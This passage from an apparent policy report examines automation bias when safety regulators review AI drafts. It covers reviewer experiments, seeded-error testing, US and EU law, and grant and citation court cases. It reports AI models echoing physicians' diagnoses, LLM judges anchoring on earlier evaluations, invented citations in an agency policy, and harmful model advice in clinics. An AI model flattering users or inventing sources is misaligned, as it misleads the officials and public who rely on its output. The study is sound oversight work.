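A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three on 199 online workers. Each worker looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, others had to click to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it.

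| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing functions | 27% | 57% |

The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. But they made no real difference to overall accuracy, which implies that people also followed slightly fewer of the right suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

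People found the forcing functions more complex to use. Across all designs, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An agency that chose its software by asking staff which version they preferred could therefore pick the one that protects them least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forcing functions to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

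*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested nineteen veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The comparison is clearest for findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the reference answers are most reliable there. When the AI was right, those who judged first scored 94 per cent and those who saw its answers from the start scored 96. When it was wrong, those who judged first scored 66 per cent and the others 62.

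With so few people, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, judging first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. No agency should keep a tool that is wrong that often. With a better tool, an agency might still want reviewers to judge first on findings where accepting a wrong draft would do far more harm than questioning a right one.

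The radiologists who judged first later revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they rejected a lot of useful advice. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last case, a fictitious AI system contradicted the witnesses. Of those who judged this case before seeing the AI's rating, 66.2 per cent got it right. After they saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change their own, only 43.2 per cent did. That was not significantly better than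 the 34.2 per cent among people who saw the AI's rating first.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong rating. Another 67 chose "medium", so the rating may have anchored some of the people who rejected it. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that judging first did not improve the AI-assisted decisions.

The radiologists may have kept their answers because they were experts, unlike the people judging defendants. The screens also differed. Radiologists who judged first could revise their own answers, but people in the criminal cases had to confirm or change the AI's rating, even if they had already given their own. An agency would probably do better to keep the reviewer's first assessment in view and ask for a reason if she changes it. Agudo and colleagues suggest having a third person settle disagreements between the human and the AI. Neither arrangement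 was part of these experiments.

Judging first did not slow the radiologists down, but each X-ray took them only two or three minutes. A full independent assessment of a reactor's cooling system could take weeks and use up most of the time the draft saves. Stein would therefore require a full assessment only for conclusions that matter to safety.

In a quicker version, the engineer might read the main evidence, then write down the hazards she expects, the calculation she most wants to see and a provisional rating. The experiments tested complete answers to small questions, so they don't show how well a partial assessment would protect her independence. It would help very little if the same AI system had already chosen or summarised the evidence she read.

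### AI as a critic of a human draft

An agency can also have the official write the draft and the AI check it for mistakes. This saves less time, but the official still has to work out the argument and gets practice from writing it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the model from the start. The other group answered first, then gave the model their answers and received its own analysis and a comparison of the two. Physicians who could use the model from the start scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. With only their usual resources, physicians scored 75 per cent.

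Physicians did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. The model alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so following its advice was usually sensible, which helps explain the result. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the trial can't show which order protects people better when the model is wrong. There was still some sign of harm. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice, scores on these decisions fell in 8 per cent of cases after they saw it and rose in 36 per cent.

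The model's opinion was not fully independent either, although it was instructed to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. In 48 per cent of a sample of 29 cases where it had received those answers, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's. In matched cases where it had not received them, this happened only 3 per cent of the time. When a physician took the model's agreement as confirmation, the model may sometimes have been repeating her own opinion.

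*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that grade other models' answers. In one part of the test, the models made corrections 47.9 per cent less often when shown an earlier evaluation. Warning the model or asking it to reason step by step did not help in a smaller test with GPT-4.1. In the main test, the models evaluated only 20 answers, though many thousands of times, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety documents.

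Telling the model to ignore the official's conclusion is a weak safeguard. Withholding the conclusion is safer. The software can give the model the evidence alone, save its analysis, and only then give it the official's draft to criticise. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the human's and the model's judgements separately in this way, but only as an idea for future research.

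Clinics in Kenya have used something close to an AI critic with real patients. Clinicians wrote notes and could amend them after a language model gave its advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics. In 118 of them, a risk in the clinician's first notes was absent from the final version. But in 115, the model gave actively harmful advice, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record.

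More risks disappeared than harmful recommendations reached the record, but this count doesn't measure how serious they were. The study also had no comparison group, so some clinicians might have corrected their notes without the model. Still, more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the record, which suggests that people who write their own drafts can still accept bad corrections to them.

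### What the reviewer sees

Developers often add explanations, hoping people will notice when the AI's reasoning is wrong. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm that biased AI did to clinicians' accuracy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that some studies found that explanations help, while others found that they increase overreliance.

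An explanation may help keep a reviewer's judgement independent if it reduces the work of checking the AI's recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check.

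Suppose a draft states that a pump has adequate margin because its design is well proven. The engineer then has a reason to agree with the claim but no quick way to check it. If the draft instead states that the pump delivers 4.0 bar (page 212) and must deliver 3.5 bar (page 14), she can check both figures in a few minutes.

Links to sources should help for the same reason, if they lead to the exact passage. With a link to a 600-page report, the reader still has to search for the evidence. The passage should also include the test conditions, or the engineer may confirm the 4.0 bar figure without learning that it applies only at full voltage. Links don't reveal evidence that the draft omits. A list of uncited documents in the file might help, though it would be long and probably mostly irrelevant.

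A confidence figure is easier to add but helped little in the one direct test here. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" whenever the simulated AI was uncertain. These participants did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Stein proposes a more informative display of what a conclusion assumes and whether a small change would reverse it.

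The experiment with veterinary radiologists suggests why a plain label can mislead. The AI put a red triangle beside any finding it had at least 60 per cent confidence in. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20 per cent of the findings with 55 to 59 per cent confidence and 48 per cent of those with 60 to 65 per cent. Radiologists who judged the images before seeing the AI's answers reported 25 and 40 per cent. This second group rarely revised its judgements, so its smaller increase probably reflects real differences between the images. The triangle probably caused the rest of the first group's increase.

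A safety tool that marks a pipe "compliant" as soon as it meets the minimum thickness could have the same effect. Showing that the pipe is 0.1 mm above the minimum, and that the measurement could be out by 0.3 mm, would give the inspector a reason to look again.

Agencies can also warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to classify tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI system. They told some students that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, and others that 80 per cent were correct. The two statements mean the same thing, but students followed fewer wrong suggestions when the message emphasised errors. In a later experiment, people who received a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

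A warning takes almost no effort to add and may do some good, but it doesn't help the reviewer identify which drafts to distrust. People can also ignore it. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

### Responsibility, training and disagreement

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Stein calls this accountability "internalised", but the experimenters imposed it, and a similar instruction did not work on professional pilots.

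What the students had to answer for matters to an agency, because a reviewer has a reason to check the calculation if she must answer for a finding's accuracy, but to skip it if she must answer for meeting a deadline. Her manager could ask her to explain how she tested a draft's main conclusion and what evidence would have changed her mind. He should ask about drafts she accepted as well as those she rejected, or she will learn that accepting them avoids an awkward conversation.

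Training works better if people see the system fail. Stein reports that pilots benefit more from practising with deliberate automation failures than from hearing that failures can happen, though the bias doesn't disappear. Similarly, in an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure followed fewer wrong diagnoses later. A general course may achieve much less. The physicians who reasoned less accurately after receiving wrong advice from a language model had all completed 20 hours of training in AI.

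An agency could build such training from its own tool's mistakes. Reviewers would judge an old draft, commit to an answer, then learn what the tool had got wrong. The exercises would need updating whenever the underlying model changed, because its typical mistakes might change too.

Stein also proposes that staff do some reviews without AI on a fixed schedule, which he compares to pilots practising for automation failures. The agency would have to keep its older tools, data and procedures in working order, and each exercise would take longer than an assisted review. No study has tested whether an occasional manual review is enough to maintain a regulator's skill. The exercises would also measure how accurate reviewers are without a draft, and an agency needs that figure to judge whether the drafts help them.

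These safeguards will do little good if disagreeing with the AI brings reviewers extra work or professional risk. Stein wants agencies to protect staff who challenge a draft from schedule pressure and damage to their reputations, and to have reviewers record their doubts and the alternatives they considered. This is also a proposal, but there is some evidence for the problem it addresses. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter a correction as well as mark the error.

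Agudo and colleagues describe a system with a similar imbalance. The authorities in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, and a second person must validate any change that an official makes to its estimate. This rule may stop careless changes, but if agreement needs no validation, it also makes agreeing easier. Sending a random sample of accepted estimates for the same check would be fairer.

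### Finding out whether reviewers still catch errors

Catalan officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2 per cent of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite. Yet only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classed as high-risk reoffended. Together these figures are worrying, but they don't prove that officials were careless. Officials may have agreed mostly about prisoners whom the system correctly classed as low-risk, and closer supervision may have kept some high-risk prisoners from reoffending.

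An office cannot tell from a high acceptance rate alone whether its reviewers are missing errors. Suppose two offices each accept 96 of 100 drafts unchanged. In the first, four drafts were wrong and the reviewers corrected all four. In the second, ten were wrong and the reviewers corrected four, so they accepted six drafts that contained errors.

Counting changes is more useful if the agency separates substantive changes from changes of wording. A reviewer who changes a pressure limit has questioned the draft, whereas one who replaces "adequate" with "sufficient" may only have read it. Stein suggests that a decline in substantive changes could be an early sign of automation bias. It could also mean that the drafts have improved, so the agency would still need to measure how many wrong drafts its reviewers catch.

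A regulator can test whether reviewers catch errors by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in AI drafts. Airports have long done something similar through threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. It then displays a message that the weapon was not real, so the screener can check the bag itself.

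The number of seeded errors an agency needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect. Suppose the catch rate was 90 per cent last year and has fallen to 75 per cent this year. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates, written as 0.90 and 0.75. The number of seeded errors needed in each year is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of seeing a false rise or fall when nothing has changed. Using 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.2775 ÷ 0.0225, which comes to 97. A slightly more exact formula gives 100.

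Seeding about 100 errors a year is feasible for a large agency but difficult for an office that issues 30 safety evaluations. Detecting a fall in reviewers' catch rate from 90 to 85 per cent would take nearly 700 seeded errors in each period. Small offices could pool their results, or test reviewers on short extracts instead of whole evaluations, though errors are easier to find in an extract.

The formula also holds only if the results are independent, which they won't be if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. Suppose each reviewer sees ten seeded errors, different reviewers take part each year, and the correlation between any two of a reviewer's results is 0.1. The agency would then need about 190 seeded errors per year, because the required number is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9.

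Ten errors are far too few to judge an individual reviewer. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 90 per cent would still catch seven or fewer out of ten about 7 per cent of the time. In a department of 50 equally good reviewers, three or four would get such a score by chance. If managers used these scores to punish people, reviewers might start rejecting sound text to be safe. The agency should therefore also record how often reviewers wrongly change correct passages.

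The errors planted to test reviewers should resemble those the tool makes. A test that used only mistyped numbers, or that included no omissions, would overstate how well reviewers catch the tool's errors. The mix of errors must stay the same from year to year, or the catch rate could fall merely because the test became harder.

Seeding can also make reviewers' measured catch rate higher than their catch rate in ordinary work. If one draft in 100 contains a real error and the agency adds errors to five more, reviewers will meet errors six times as often and may stay more alert as a result. The added errors would also be useful as training, since they would expose reviewers to failures.

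The greatest danger of seeding errors in drafts to test reviewers is that one ends up in a real licence or recommendation. Closed cases are safest because no decision depends on the result, but reviewers may recognise an old case or realise they are being tested. If the agency uses live cases, it should put the error in a copy of the draft and keep the clean version separate. Someone outside the review team would keep a list of all seeded errors. When the reviewer submits her assessment, the software would reveal the error and return the clean draft, which she would have to check before signing. The software would also block publication of any copy that contained a seeded error.

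These steps are a suggestion based on how airports test screeners, but text is harder to contain than an image. A reviewer may quote the false figure in an email or use it in another calculation before she submits her assessment. The agency would therefore have to tell her quickly that the figure was false and trace where it had gone, and it should never plant one in a draft that someone might need to act on within hours.

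## What do law and official guidance require of an agency that uses AI drafts?

US law lets a safety agency draft with AI, but the agency must still give reasons that fit the evidence, and a court can set aside a rule if the agency doesn't. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, though it probably doesn't cover most of the tools a safety regulator would use for drafting. None of the rules and guidance below specifically requires an agency to measure how many wrong drafts its reviewers catch.

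### Reasons a court can check

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a US agency making a rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and explain the final rule. It doesn't have to agree with the comments, but it must respond to the significant ones. If a manufacturer warned the FAA that an ADS-B In display would not fit older cockpits, the FAA could still require the display, but it would have to explain why it was doing so despite the objection.

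People harmed by a rule can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". In a 1983 case about airbags and automatic seat belts, the Supreme Court listed four faults that make a rule arbitrary, and an AI draft could introduce any of them.

| Fault | Invented example from an AI-drafted rule on ADS-B In |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider | The draft exempts some airlines because their share prices have fallen |
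| It ignored an important aspect of the problem | The draft never discusses helicopters |
| Its explanation contradicts the evidence | The draft says an alert would have come too late in the Potomac collision, although the first simulated alert came 59 seconds before impact |
| Its reasoning is too implausible to be a matter of opinion or expertise | The draft assumes that owners can equip every aircraft overnight |

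The law treats a fault the same way whether an official or a model introduced it. A draft with no false statements could still fail in court if it never discusses helicopters.

Courts tolerate some mistakes because the APA requires them to consider whether an error did any harm. A rule that cites one invented study among twenty real ones might therefore survive. A court would be much more likely to strike down a pressure limit if the invented study were its only support. The agency's lawyers usually could not fix the problem by finding a real study afterwards, because a court judges a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it issued it.

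A harder question is whether a rule is lawful if its reasons are sound but no official thought them through. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that an agency can't meet its duties by rubber-stamping a model's output or only proofreading it. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, was writing about the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini. He calls his arguments reasonable but "untested".

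An agency could reply that its leaders have always signed text that others wrote, and that a court should judge the published reasons rather than how they were written. That is a fair defence of an AI-drafted explanation that an official has checked. It works less well for replies to public comments, because the agency has a duty to consider the comments. If a model summarised them and wrote the replies, and nobody at the agency looked at either, it is hard to say that the agency considered the comments, even if the replies are good.

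The APA offers little protection against a bad safety recommendation. Courts can normally review only final agency action, which completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. NTSB recommendations are not binding, and in *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015) a federal appeals court refused to review the Board's accident reports. If an AI draft led the Board to recommend the wrong equipment, an airline probably could not sue until the FAA turned the recommendation into a rule.

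### The studies that nobody could find

The closest ruling so far is *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued on 19 August 2026. The department, the FDA's parent agency, had changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy so that programmes had to teach "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how the healthy body works. According to a declaration from the plaintiffs' side, five of the seven articles that the department cited could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and three resembled articles in other journals.

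The court called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and found the policy likely to be arbitrary and capricious. Anyone could have looked up the seven articles in an afternoon, so either nobody did or nobody acted on the result.

However, the court did not find that the department had used AI. It also ruled against the department because the department had not defined important terms, had not explained why every programme should teach abstinence, and had itself acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. The policy might well have failed even if its footnotes had contained no errors. The case concerned grant notices rather than a safety rule, although the same legal test applies to both.

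Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stops the department from applying the policy only while the case continues, and the government can appeal. No US court appears to have decided whether an agency may adopt a final rule that AI largely wrote.

Government lawyers have had similar trouble. In July 2026, a judge in Michigan could not find a case that the government had cited in a dispute over an immigration detainee, and the page it gave belonged to a case about commercial arbitration. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026), the judge thought AI had probably produced the citation and warned the government not to do it again, but imposed no penalty. A judge has good reason to look up the cases in a short filing, but fewer people are likely to check every footnote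 in a rule hundreds of pages long.

### Finding out that AI wrote the draft

Invented studies are a clue to the public that AI may have been involved, but a draft that cites real sources gives no such clue, even if it misreads them. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, so people who might challenge a rule on that ground don't know which ones to challenge.

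The presumption of regularity makes this harder, because courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Dooling thinks this may have been acceptable when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules, but says that AI "undermines it completely". That goes slightly too far, because an official who tests every argument in an AI draft still controls it. But an outsider can't distinguish her from a colleague who accepted the draft unread, and the presumption protects both equally.

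The dispute became more public over the summer. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported on 27 July growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. On 13 August, Bloomberg reported that former federal officials had warned that courts might overturn actions associated with AI. In its summary *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each public comment supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Transportation Department uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment.

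The summary also cites an AI specialist's view that people generally can't tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions. An agency has to explain its own decision, and it could still do so if it used AI only to sort the letters. The greater danger is that sorting comments by sentiment treats them like votes, when one engineer's well-founded objection may matter more than ten thousand letters of support.

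Skerry's memo *Don't Believe the Hype* suggests that courts could treat AI like the mathematical models agencies use to set standards. An agency might then have to explain how the tool was designed, what staff asked it and how they checked the answers. Skerry wrote the memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. The comparison with mathematical models is persuasive if AI selects or weighs the evidence for a rule, but much less so if it only shortens the sentences.

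Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. An inventory might show that the Transportation Department has a drafting tool, but it wouldn't show which rules the department drafted with it.

Even with disclosure, software can affect which reasons reach the court. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that US disability examiners must use when they first assess a claim. It leads them through a fixed series of questions and produces the official explanation of their decision. One update stopped examiners from mistakenly basing a decision on a particular rule, without any change to the regulations. Talbert worries that if software blocks a lawful line of reasoning, the record won't show that it is missing, and a court will have no reason to ask about it.

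The predefined prompts in the NRC's SimplifAI could have a similar effect, because courts and the public would not see which questions the prompts leave out. Publishing them would let outside engineers look for gaps.

### White House rules on high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget set the current rules for agencies' use of AI in Memorandum M-25-21. The memo pushes agencies to adopt AI faster, though Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) notes that it does not explicitly call for AI to write regulations.

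The memo sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test a high-impact tool before deploying it, assess its likely effects, monitor it in use, train the people who operate it and ensure suitable human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements.

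Whether a drafting tool falls under the stricter rules depends mostly on whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. If an engineer works through the evidence on a cooling pump, reaches her own conclusion and uses AI only to write it up, her analysis is the basis. If she instead reads an AI-drafted finding that the pump is safe, checks two citations and signs it, the AI's output is in effect the basis. The same tool could therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another.

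An agency has to do the required testing only after it has classified a tool as high-impact, but to classify the tool correctly, it needs to know how much its reviewers depend on the drafts. An agency that sincerely believes its experts check everything will probably decide that the stricter rules don't apply, and so may never discover that it was wrong.

An agency may class few of its AI uses as high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2025 inventory had 82 entries, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), and the agency classed only two as high-impact, one of them not yet deployed. Many of the others were routine, such as scheduling meetings, so the low number isn't evidence of evasion. But the agency is investigating whether AI could summarise and evaluate some of the studies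 that companies must submit with pesticide applications. If reviewers came to rely on those evaluations when deciding whether a pesticide was safe, the agency would find it hard to justify leaving that use out of the high-impact category.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop an AI system, and deployers, who use it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people will make.

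Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch in how it divides responsibility. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where the provider can't control a reviewer's workload or fatigue. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have a duty to address the bias where they control its causes.

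They also warn that providers may treat Article 14 as a duty to display a notice, although the Act requires oversight to be effective. A provider could also overcorrect by attaching a doubt to every finding. This might protect the provider if something went wrong, but the regulator would suffer the consequences of rejecting sound findings.

The duty would be hard to enforce because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. A reviewer can make the same mistake for other reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions in which people worked, including the time stamps on their decisions. Approving a 200-page draft in four minutes would be strong evidence that a reviewer had not checked it. Time stamps would be less useful for detecting reviewers who behaved like some students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, who opened every reading they needed but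 did not take in what it showed.

To prove automation bias, a court would also need to know what the right decision was. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, an AI system selects job candidates, and its provider and user disagree about what counts as fair. Safety findings have a different problem, because a question such as whether a pump will survive an earthquake may have a correct answer that nobody learns for decades.

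### Would a regulator's tool be high-risk?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which the European Commission estimated at 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. It can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings.

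A tool that drafts findings about aircraft or reactors would usually fall into neither category. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, but a program that writes a report about a power station doesn't run it. An inspectorate that investigates crimes might come closer to being covered if it used AI to assess the reliability of evidence.

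A use listed in Annex III can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the decision. A system can qualify by performing only a "preparatory task" for an assessment. A draft that already contains a conclusion goes well beyond preparation, even if an official makes the assessment afterwards, and the experiments on anchoring suggest that it can influence the official's decision. A tool that puts documents in date order has a much better claim to the exemption. The exemption isn't available for systems that profile individual people.

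The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, from July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

If an EU regulator built a high-risk drafting tool for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer. That would remove the legal split between the two roles that worries Laux and Ruschemeier, but the same split could reappear inside the agency if its software team controlled the design and its licensing managers controlled the workload. Regulators whose tools are not high-risk still have other duties. For example, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions.

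### Nuclear guidance looks outward

Nuclear regulators already know a good deal about how automation affects people, but they mostly apply that knowledge to the companies they regulate. NRC staff use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) to judge an applicant's plans for the people who will run a plant. They look at how the applicant divided tasks between people and machines, and whether it tested the control room with operators in realistic scenarios. A companion document, NUREG-0700, has detailed criteria for displays, alarms and other equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency's human factors guide, SSG-51, also concerns the design of nuclear power plants.

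An NRC reviewer can therefore ask a company to show that its operators would notice if an automatic system failed, but these documents don't require the NRC to show that its own engineers would notice if SimplifAI left out a hazard. The difference in emphasis is reasonable because a mistake in a control room can damage a plant within minutes, while other people may still correct a mistake in a draft. But a wrong safety evaluation could affect every reactor of the same design.

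The NRC could apply much of the same method to its own reviews. It could list the judgements that a review requires, decide which of them AI should draft, and test its engineers on realistic files before putting the tool into general use. The main difficulty is that experts may disagree about the right answer in a licensing file, whereas the fault in a control-room simulator is known. Using old cases in which a problem later came to light would partly address this.

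### What a signature is worth

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a human has the final word.

The evidence supports the second half of this argument better than the first. Human checks catch some errors. The Swedish doctors, for instance, corrected up to 60 per cent of the software's wrong heart diagnoses. But an agency that only promises human review hasn't shown that its own reviewers can do as well, and it may have bought a worse tool because it expected them to catch the errors.

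Article 50 of the AI Act, which isn't limited to high-risk systems, contains an example of what worries Green. It requires organisations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A regulator that published a signed, AI-drafted safety report could probably rely on this exception. Readers would then not be told that AI drafted the report, even if the review had been poor.

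Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. For a drafting tool, that evidence could include the share of draft errors that reviewers catch. These requirements would delay useful tools, and a small office might struggle to collect enough data, so they make most sense for drafts that could affect a safety decision, not for meeting notes.

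An agency still needs a named official who can refuse a bad draft and answer questions about a signed one, and the law often gives the power to decide to a particular office. A ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) shows what can happen when the person who signs doesn't really decide. It concerned the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth roughly $100 million according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

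Two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project, had asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They used its answers to help choose which grants to cancel, and sent the termination letters under the name of the humanities agency's chairman. He had recommended keeping some of the grants, but they overruled him. He later could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and the court called his signature "a fig leaf".

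The government also tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers. The court rejected this because the staff had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the results, as Ascher explains in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026). So an agency that adopts a model's reasons can't count on blaming the model for them.

The ruling did not rest on the APA, and people from outside the agency, not ChatGPT, took the decision away from the chairman. Even so, the court's questions about him would be good ones to ask any reviewer of an AI draft: whether she could have refused to sign it, and whether she can explain why it is right.

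Holding a reviewer responsible for a draft is fair only if she had the time and authority to change it. If her managers give her thirty drafts a week and a tool she did not choose, her signature mainly protects them from blame, as TRADESAFE's survey experiment suggested. An agency could avoid this by also requiring a signature from the manager who approved the tool and set the workload. The reviewer would be responsible for the finding, and the manager for having evidence that reviewers with that workload can catch the tool's mistakes.
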